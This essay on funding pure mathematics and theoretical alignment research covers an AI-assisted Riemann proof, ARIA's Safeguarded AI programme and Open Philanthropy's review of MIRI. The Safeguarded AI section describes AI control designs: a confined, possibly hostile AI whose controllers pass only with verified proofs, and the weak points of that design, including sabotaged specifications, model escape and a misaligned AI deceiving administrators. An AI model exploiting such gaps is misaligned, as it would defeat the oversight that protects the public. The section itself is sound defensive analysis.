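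Flexner argued for this kind of support in a 1939 essay, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He thought James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them, had done the real work behind radio, though Guglielmo Marconi usually gets the credit. Neither Maxwell nor Hertz was looking for a practical use. Flexner admitted that much curiosity-driven research never becomes useful, and did not think it had to. The essay's examples are all successes, though, so a patron cannot use them to estimate how often such research pays off.

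Complete freedom may not suit everyone either. The physicist Richard Feynman, who turned down an offer from the Institute, thought that people without students or duties had nothing to fall back on when they ran out of ideas.

The Simons Foundation, which the mathematician and hedge-fund manager Jim Simons set up with his wife Marilyn, keeps a little more control. In 2012 it launched the Simons Investigators programme, which gave each mathematician, physicist or computer scientist it selected $100,000 a year in research funds for five years. Universities nominate the candidates. Investigators agree to no milestones, but after five years the foundation reviews their scientific impact and can renew the support for another five. This resembles the arrangement that works best for exploration in Manso's model.

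### Judging a problem before anyone has solved it

Andrew Wiles gave onlookers little to judge while he was proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been unproved since around 1637. He began in 1986, after Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and worked on it at Princeton University for seven years, telling almost nobody. To avoid suspicion, he published other results a little at a time. A programme manager reviewing his work each quarter would have seen a few small papers on other subjects. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but referees found a gap, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

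Ribet's result was the sort of evidence a patron can use. It connected an isolated puzzle to a conjecture that many number theorists cared about, so even a failed attempt at a proof might produce something useful to them. It did not indicate how long a proof would take. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for famous problems, makes a similar distinction in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). It wants challenges that force mathematicians to develop new structures and methods, rather than "fiendish crosswords".

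### From remainders to secret messages

People who argue for patience toward pure mathematics often cite public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its best-known method, RSA, uses very old number theory.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1640 | Fermat, a judge in Toulouse, states a rule about the remainders of powers |
| 1763 | Leonhard Euler, on the payroll of the Berlin Academy, publishes a more general rule |
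| 1801 | Carl Friedrich Gauss, on a stipend from the Duke of Brunswick, publishes a systematic theory of remainders |
| 1940 | The number theorist G. H. Hardy writes that nobody has yet found a warlike use for the subject |
| 1973 | Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovers the method, which the agency keeps secret until 1997 |
| 1977 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discover it independently and name it RSA |

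The number 33, which is 3 × 11, illustrates what Euler contributed. Euler's rule is that any number sharing no factor with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when it is raised to the 20th power and divided by 33. The 20 comes from the two factors: (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.

Someone who wants to receive secret messages publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3. To send the message 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient has a secret exponent, 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20. When divided by 33, 31⁷ leaves the same remainder as 4²¹, which by Euler's theorem is 4, the original message.

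Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret exponent. Real keys therefore use numbers hundreds of digits long, and RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring them, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains.

RSA came 214 years after Euler's paper. The theory was ready long before anyone had a use for it, because the method needs machines that can multiply enormous numbers. The Berlin Academy could not have foreseen this use, and milestones would not have helped it do so. But writers tell this story because it ended well, and they rarely write about the theories of the same age that found no use.

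### How often mathematics leads to a patent

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) avoided selecting only successful research by starting from the whole scientific literature. Ramberg (2017) reports in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* that they traced citations between 32 million articles from 1945 to 2013 and nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015. An article has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, 2 if a patent cites another article that cites it, and so on.

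Of the articles cited at least once, 80% were linked to a later patent through a chain of citations. Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other science in the study, but mathematics still had substantial indirect links. On average, about six years passed between an article and a patent that cited it directly. Indirect links typically took up to 20 years, and Jones concluded that discoveries produce practical benefits within a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years.

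These figures are much better evidence than the story of RSA, but they overstate the practical use of pure research. The 80% leaves out articles that nobody ever cited. Long citation chains also link almost any cited article to a patent. Suppose that patents directly cite only 1% of articles, chosen at random, and that ten new articles cite each existing one. The chance that a patent cites at least one of those ten is about 10%. It rises to 63% for the hundred articles at the next step, and a link is practically certain for the thousand after that, even if the patented invention never needed the original theorem.

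The delays are probably also too short, at least for mathematics, because they cover all the sciences together and a field farther from patents is likely to take longer. The data also begin in 1945, so they cannot include a delay as long as the one between Euler and RSA. A patron can reasonably expect a large body of mathematics to contribute something to technology within a few decades, but the study does not support expecting this of a single mathematician.

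### Does freedom produce better research?

Patronage also rests on the belief that good researchers do better work when nobody demands quick results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known test of this belief, comes from biology and compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

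HHMI appoints people for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it does not renew an appointment, it reduces the funding gradually. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and predefined deliverables, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would have appointed them, and gave more weight to prize winners with a higher probability. They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If appointees went from two top papers to five while similar prize winners went from two to three, the estimated effect of an HHMI appointment would be two extra papers.

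| Output of HHMI investigators | Compared with similar scientists |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

HHMI investigators produced almost twice as many top papers. They also produced more failures, which the study takes as a sign of bolder research. This is weak evidence, because failures rose by about the same proportion as total papers, so the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The better evidence of exploration is that the investigators moved towards new topics after their appointment.

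HHMI may also have chosen people who were about to succeed anyway. Suppose two biologists have identical publication records, but one has just made a major discovery and not yet published it. A panel that hears both describe their current work will appoint the one with the discovery, and the papers that follow will look like an effect of HHMI's generous terms. Weighting by past record cannot remove this error, because the discovery is not in the record. Comparing changes over time cannot remove it either, because the change would have come without HHMI.

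A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, used similar weighting to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants for early-career medical awards. It found no significant effect on the number of papers or citations, although winners later attracted considerably more research income. This result does not contradict the American one, because the awards did not come with HHMI's terms, but it suggests that money and prestige alone may do little for a scientist's output. A patron could test whether its own support helps by choosing at random among the last few candidates when its advisers cannot separate them, then tracking both winners and losers.

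The HHMI result transfers only partly to mathematics. A biologist who loses a grant may have to dismiss staff and close a laboratory, so fear of failure strongly affects what they try. A mathematician with a permanent university post can usually keep working on a hard problem after losing a grant, as long as teaching leaves enough time. HHMI's terms would help such a person less, but they might greatly help a young mathematician on short contracts, who risks not getting another post after three years without a paper.

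In both fields, a project may fail because the researcher took a risk or because they did little work. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) concludes, much as Manso did, that rewards meant to encourage effort therefore tend to discourage risk. Patrons of mathematics partly avoid this problem by choosing people who would work hard without supervision. They can also ask colleagues whether a mathematician has been working, because someone who has spent two unsuccessful years on a problem can normally explain which approaches failed and why.

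### Prizes for named problems

A patron can also leave the choice of researcher open and pay whoever solves a problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which the businessman Landon Clay had founded two years earlier, offered $1 million for each of seven problems. The procedure in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which date from 2018, is slow on purpose:

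1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute accepts, publishes the solution. Nobody can submit a solution to the institute directly.
2. Mathematicians examine it for at least two years.
3. The institute decides whether they generally accept it. It can consider how many independent articles, conferences and awards the solution has attracted, and how good they are.
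4. If the solution merits detailed consideration, the institute appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, and then decides.

The institute can leave the search for candidates to others, because mathematicians could hardly overlook a plausible solution to one of these problems. It also gives special attention to earlier work that a solution crucially depends on, and can include that work's author in the award.

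By late 2026 the institute had awarded only one of the seven prizes, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002 and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026), but he declined the money.

A prize of this kind costs the patron nothing until somebody succeeds, but it does not pay for the years of work beforehand. If a mathematician has a 2% chance of solving one of the problems, the prize is worth $20,000 to them on average, and any payment comes years after the work. A Simons Investigator on the 2012 terms would receive $1 million in research funds over ten years, with or without a solution. *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, despite the $1 million prize.

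The Clay Mathematics Institute offered the prize money mainly to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to encourage work on the deepest of them and to honour historic achievements, rather than to pay mathematicians for their work. In an article about its founder, the institute said it hoped that an answer to the Riemann hypothesis would not meet with "incomprehension and indifference".

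### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating that count is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for the primes below a number N never grows much faster than the square root of N.

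On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and came with no paper explaining the argument. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real figure was about 60,000.

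Volunteers needed one day to establish that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

- Lean's shared mathematical library, Mathlib, states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
- The code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
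- Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two whose developers have formally proved that they cannot accept a false one.

Specialists spent years on Perelman's proof before they agreed on it. AI has also made it faster to find faults in proofs that people write. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved a general form of the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

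The Clay Institute congratulated nobody on winning a prize. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, it called the announcement historic but expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

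The 2018 rules require general acceptance and do not mention understanding, but the institute now explains that acceptance comes from understanding. That was true for most of the history of mathematics, because people had to follow a proof to be convinced by it. But according to Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected mathematicians to accept this proof before anyone understood it. The institute will have to decide whether it is paying for acceptance or understanding. It has time to decide, because the two-year rule would exclude a prize before November 2028 even if a suitable journal had published the proof on the day of its release.

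In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further by seeking to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share. They argue that proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle check one without trusting anybody else. But anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code, and mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read. The question of whether the hypothesis is true is settled. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case when they complain that the code has not yet given people any insight into why it is true.

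When the Clay Institute chose its problems, it assumed that solving them would take deep innovations with uses far beyond the problems themselves. Patrons could therefore treat a solution as good evidence that mathematicians understood more than before. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that inference less reliable. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. People may still find new ideas in the proof once they have studied it.

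The episode also shows how badly experts can misjudge how far off a solution is. Zador recalls that in October 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that AI could not yet tackle the Riemann hypothesis and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. Peers may judge well which mathematicians and problems deserve support but still have little idea when a solution will come.

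### What patrons can buy once proofs are cheap

Most of the famous theorems of the past took a gifted person years to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which its AI had produced from a single prompt, according to Kakaes. When proofs are this plentiful, a patron gains little by paying for one more, but someone still has to decide what is worth proving, state it correctly and work out what the answer means.

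A machine can prove endless true statements that nobody needs. The Riemann hypothesis was worth proving because mathematicians had spent more than a century deriving other results from it, and all of those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Finding a question with such consequences takes knowledge of a whole field. Patrons can judge a mathematician's questions much as they always have, by asking other mathematicians which ones have changed their own work.

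**Definitions.** A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from definitions, even if the definitions are useless. Mathematicians do not count 1 as a prime, for example, so that 12 breaks down into primes in only one way, 2 × 2 × 3. If 1 were a prime, 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 would be another, and many theorems would become awkward to state. Alpöge's proof could be verified quickly because experts had already written and vetted Mathlib's definitions. Few university departments reward such work, so it is a good use of a patron's money.

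A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examine OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's seven, which concerns the motion of fluids. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. A reader who checked only that the code compiled would not have learned whether the written argument was sound.

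Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof, but some people began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and separates one very hard estimate from the better-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis, so that specialists can see where to look first.

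A patron could pay for more work on explaining and simplifying proofs through workshops, survey articles and long fellowships for people who explain well. The results are easier to assess than the original search for a proof was. Reviewers can ask whether the argument has become shorter, whether mathematicians who had no part in it can teach it, and whether anyone has used its ideas to solve a different problem. Shortness alone would be a poor test, because a short proof can be as obscure as a long one.

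This work may not stay scarce either. AI may soon write explanations and propose definitions as well as people do, and Alpöge expects that the proof can become much simpler. A patron planning ten years of support should therefore leave researchers free to hand tasks to machines as AI improves, and should not tie the money to tasks that seem to require people in 2026.

Tao had warned in September that a company could use enormous computing power to solve a famous problem privately and add almost nothing to mathematics, a scenario summarised in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). For patrons, part of the remedy is to give mathematicians access to AI tools. Flexner could equip a great mathematician with a blackboard, but Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised questions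 about authorship, credit and open access to such tools. A five-year salary will support less research if the recipient has to work without them.

Old-fashioned patronage may still have helped. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge was a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows before joining Anthropic. The society gives young scholars three years to study what they like. Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and he steered Claude from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Nobody can say whether he would have managed this without the fellowship, and the society could not have asked for the result in advance.

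When proofs are easy to produce, the choice of definitions matters even more in agent foundations. Number theorists had agreed for generations on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, so volunteers could compare Alpöge's code with that statement. Researchers who study agency have no agreed statement to check against. A machine could prove a thousand theorems about "agents" under some definition, and a patron would still need people to judge whether any real AI system fits it.

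## Safeguarded AI: an ARPA-style programme for mathematical safety guarantees

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays mathematicians to write definitions that must match real systems, such as power grids, closely enough for people to rely on proofs about them. Its Safeguarded AI programme applies the ARPA model to a hard-world agenda. ARIA launched the programme in early 2024, stopped its largest planned award in late 2025 and published a new plan in May 2026.

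### How a gatekeeper would work

In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, started from the limits of testing. If a model gives no unsafe answer to 1,000 randomly chosen questions of one kind, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions, but learns little about other kinds. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions, such as every plausible pattern of demand on a power grid.

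Such a guarantee needs three parts, which Dalrymple and his co-authors set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes the relevant part of the world mathematically. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI system meets the specification. ARIA calls the combination a gatekeeper, because it would let an AI system act only within verified limits. For a power grid, the procedure would be roughly this:

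1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, and people review every change to it.
2. The people affected decide which risks are acceptable. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. A powerful AI system, which its operators keep securely confined, designs a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
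4. A simple program checks the proof, and the operators install the controller only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple also described a version that checks actions one at a time. Before each action, the verifier must confirm that a backup controller could bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The grid starts in a state from which the backup can bring it to safety, and every permitted action leads to another such state, so the backup can always do so.

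This argument needs more care when it involves probabilities. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk and the controller acts every second, the risk could add up to more than 8% in a day. The specification therefore has to limit the total risk over a period, not just the risk of each action.

The design is attractive if alignment turns out to be hard, because it does not require anyone to know the confined AI's goals. A hostile AI could propose a dangerous controller, but it could not find a valid proof that the controller was safe, provided that the world model and the specification were right. The weak point is this reliance on the model and specification. If the engineers left ice storms out of the model, for example, the proof would not show that the controller was safe in an ice storm.

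Dalrymple therefore wanted to begin with systems that experts already understand and can predict, and to keep checking whether incoming data matched the model. But many of the dangers that worry alignment researchers arise outside such systems. For example, nobody has a mathematical model of how people respond to a persuasive AI.

A safe grid controller would also not stop a company from building a dangerous AI elsewhere. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade rival governments and companies to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if the approach took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In a revised thesis, he estimated that they currently expected 30 years and 3%, and he hoped to shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures are illustrative and come from a simplified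 model, but they show that much of the programme's value depended on changing those expectations.

### Money, tests and dates

ARIA promised £59m over four years in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The table shows how much ARIA planned to spend on each part of the programme. The figure for social research is from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's own documents give two different figures for the second phase of applications.

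| Part | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: languages for models, specifications and proofs | £3.5m | Funded |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | Funded |
| Social research, such as who decides on acceptable risks | £3.4m | Kept in the 2026 plan |
| Machine learning: preparing proposals | £1m | Funded |
| Machine learning: main award | £18m | Cancelled |
| Applications: about ten pilot projects | £5.4m | Funded |
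| Applications: two to four working products | £8.2m or £8.4m | Cancelled |

ARIA judged each kind of work differently. Theorists could change problems quarterly or even monthly, and Dalrymple planned to judge them mainly by how much they built on one another's work. This test rewards cooperation, but a group can build on its own ideas for years without producing anything engineers can use.

ARIA's call for the software teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set quarterly milestones and a go/no-go review after 12 months. To pass, a team building the core software had to show that it had worked out in detail what the software must do. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked applicants for the main machine-learning award to propose measures of progress, score existing AI tools on them and forecast how much the scores would rise with general improvements in AI. ARIA could then estimate how much the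 grant itself would add.

For the applications, Dalrymple wanted an AI system that beat existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), set the more ambitious goal of having an operator use such a system in practice by 2028.

The machine-learning call also set dates for the rest of the programme. The theorists were to deliver a full specification of their language in September 2026, the software teams were to finish a year later, and the application teams were to deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027. The organisation that won the £18m was to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and later maintain the code, so when ARIA cancelled the award, it also lost the planned judge of that milestone and owner of the finished software.

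### The change of direction

In April 2025, ARIA had warned applicants in the first machine-learning call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that it might fund nobody. Applications for the £18m closed on 1 October. Each had to be 30–50 pages long and include conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that around the time of the deadline he told two colleagues he would more likely than not select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

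Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18m, nearly a third of the budget, to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had originally thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. A gatekeeper would not protect people from an attacker who already has direct access to a powerful model, but software without exploitable flaws would.

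By the end of April, Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann and become a technical adviser. He had led the programme for almost three years, the usual term for an ARIA director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so she knew it far better than an outside hire would have.

In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gave a second reason for the change. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple had not mentioned this in the November interview, and Ammann offered no specific evidence for it.

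The agency then offered £20m for cybersecurity in a new call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It planned to give three to six teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build important software components, such as a secure gateway to a water company's network, and prove that the components have stated security properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and writing proofs, an independent group of attackers spends a week trying to break the result, and the team spends the last week reviewing the attack and setting a new target with ARIA.

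The attackers look for anything the specification doesn't cover. ARIA pays them under a service contract with milestones tied to the cycles, while the builders receive research grants.

ARIA still gives £59m as the total. The parts of the original plan that it funded or kept add up to £27.5m, and the transferred £18m and the new £20m would bring that to £65.5m, so either some parts cost less than planned or the sums overlap.

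### The two theses compared

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that gatekeepers make powerful AI safe to use in critical systems, and build international support for using it only that way | Make mathematical proof fast and cheap enough to secure software first and physical systems later |
| Intended user | Experts who run power grids, supply chains or clinical trials | Large numbers of AI agents, and the people who direct and audit them |
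| Test of success | An AI system that beats existing operations in at least one field | Verified systems that real users can compare with existing ones, and tools that others keep using after 2027 |
| Value in a hard world | A way to use an AI system without trusting it | Fewer software flaws for a misaligned AI to exploit, and tools that might later support gatekeepers |

The last row is an inference from the two plans, and the difference is large. Under the 2024 plan, the gatekeeper would restrict the dangerous AI itself, while the 2026 plan mainly strengthens the systems that AI might attack. ARIA also wants to secure the computers that run AI models, which matters a great deal in a hard world because it could make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape.

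ARIA deliberately left out attacks that depend on deceiving people, on badly configured systems or on compromised suppliers. It estimated that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. A misaligned AI that found the software secure could still try to deceive an administrator by email.

The new plan also relies more on AI. The proof checker will reject a false proof from an untrustworthy model, but AI agents will also help people write the specifications. If a specification omits an important requirement, whether by mistake or sabotage, the proof can still pass. Ammann therefore wants better ways for people to audit specifications. She also treats it as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. That assumption may well be false if alignment is hard.

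Even so, the new plan could be worth more overall. If, in a hard world, secure software is worth a tenth as much as working gatekeepers, the new plan must be ten times as likely as the old one to both succeed and be used to be equally valuable. That is conceivable, because the old plan required rival governments and companies to agree to restrict their most powerful AI, while a secure gateway can protect a water company without anyone else's consent.

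### Awards and results by December 2026

In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. It gave no reasons for the closures, and some projects may have reached their planned end. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety was among those closed.

Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on how to combine stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. Engineers need such methods because nobody can verify an entire power grid in one step. Ammann cites the paper in her thesis.

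In one of the application pilots, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. The team built mathematical models of their processes and is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation but falls well short of the 2024 goal of an AI system that outperforms current operations.

The cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September, so a team that started on time could have completed its first cycle by the end of October. On 3 December ARIA was still promising to announce the successful applicants in the coming months and was inviting further applications. It may well have made awards without naming the winners. Outsiders cannot judge the work until ARIA publishes the winners' specifications, proofs and attack reports.

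### New evidence or an easier goal?

On a favourable reading, ARIA used the ARPA model as intended. It spent at most £1m on preparing proposals before deciding whether to spend £18m, and it stopped when AI companies looked likely to soon provide what the £18m would have bought. A director whose career depended on the original plan might have funded the best applicant regardless. Dalrymple also moved the money to open tools and a common mathematical language, which companies have less reason to build for others to use.

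The evidence from 2026 partly supports this view. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a benchmark on which existing AI models, given only a formal specification, produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI was clearly becoming useful for finding proofs about software. But the £18m was also meant to pay for AI that helps experts build accurate models of complicated physical systems, which this benchmark does not test.

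A critic could reply that ARIA moved from a distant safety goal to results it could show before the programme ends in 2027. Dalrymple said that the agency needed to make an impact sooner and that feedback is faster in information technology. ARIA had left verified software out of its 2024 applications call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. It planned a separate call for such work, but by 2026 verified software had become the main application.

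DARPA had also shown years earlier, in its HACMS programme, that verified software could withstand determined attackers, including on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026. Her experience may have made cybersecurity more appealing, although Dalrymple had already proposed a verified firewall before she started.

Fisher announced a new list of ARIA's research areas in *Opportunity spaces* in August 2026, and the list no longer includes "Mathematics for Safe AI", the area Safeguarded AI had belonged to. ARIA moved the programme to "Trust Everything, Everywhere" and promised that current projects would continue as planned. The new area may still support gatekeepers after 2027, but nobody has promised that it will.

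The favourable reading fits the cancelled £18m award better, because Dalrymple gave a specific reason that others can check. The case is more mixed for the applications. Open access to dangerous AI is a good reason to secure software urgently, but a test on a power grid would be just as informative about whether gatekeepers work.

Giving the leading AI models of 2027 the tasks that the £18m was meant to fund would help show which reading is right. If they can help engineers build a sound model of a power grid and can train a controller that provably keeps risks within limits, Dalrymple was right that the capabilities would arrive without ARIA. If they can do this only for software, the cancelled work was still needed. A successful cybersecurity demonstration would not distinguish the two readings, because we would expect one under either.

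How ARIA uses the finished tools will also matter. Ammann has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. If ARIA used it to test gatekeepers on physical systems, the work on cybersecurity would look like a first step towards the original goal.

ARIA could also publish the forecasts Dalrymple made before the decision and any conditions under which it would return to the original plan. If he had written down in 2024 how capable models would have to become to make the machine-learning award unnecessary, outsiders could check whether models had reached that level by October 2025.

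## How theoretical alignment research has reported progress and been judged

ARIA can hire attackers to test the software funded through its Safeguarded AI programme. Agent foundations research and the Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of neural networks, however, mainly produce theorems, which can be correct without bringing anyone closer to aligned AI. Funders and researchers have tried to judge this work through expert review, prizes, outside readers who check the proofs and, since 2025, a numerical target.

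### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was the main center of agent foundations research and had done full-time technical research only since 2013. The money would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

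MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute.

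| Reviewers | What they did |
|---|---|
| Four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei | Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers |
| Seven computer science professors and a graduate student | One or two of them reviewed each written paper |
| Daniel Dewey, a programme officer | Spent about 100 hours on whether the agenda could make AI safer |
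| Dewey and Christiano | Reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had presented but not yet written up |

The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing what they had found. Most reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one praised the paper on self-reasoning programs. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

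The advisers also doubted that the agenda mattered much. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, so the advisers were at least right to consider that case.

Their verdict on the quality of the work is harder to interpret. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for the necessary discussion. Suppose reviewers have an 80% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI has made real progress and a 95% chance if it hasn't. A funder who starts at even odds should then lower the probability of real progress only to 46% after a poor review.

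Open Philanthropy knew that its reviewers might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The funder took his optimism as a sign that he might understand the work better, though he might also have been sympathetic because it was close to his own.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant. Part of the money was for things other than the reviewed papers, such as MIRI's early description of the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted the amount to signal that it saw value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. It planned to reassess MIRI after two years, when it would want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

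It changed its mind sooner, and in October 2017 gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017), 2.5 times as much per year as before and about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of the fifth result, logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The funder was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field.

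Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. The new review persuaded it only that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which is enough reason to fund a risky project. ARPA-E's directors made a similar choice when they gave more weight to a proposal's highest score than to its lowest.

But the strength of such evidence depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of being enthusiastic about valuable research and a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about worthless research. If the funder asks one person and gets an enthusiastic review, an initial 10% chance that the research is valuable rises to 31%. If the funder asks ten people and learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, it rises to 20%. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's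 work, but it did not publish how many people it had consulted.

### What logical induction achieved

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner must assign a probability of 100% to every provable statement, including those that nobody has proved yet. In practice, people and machines have to guess whether an unproved statement is true.

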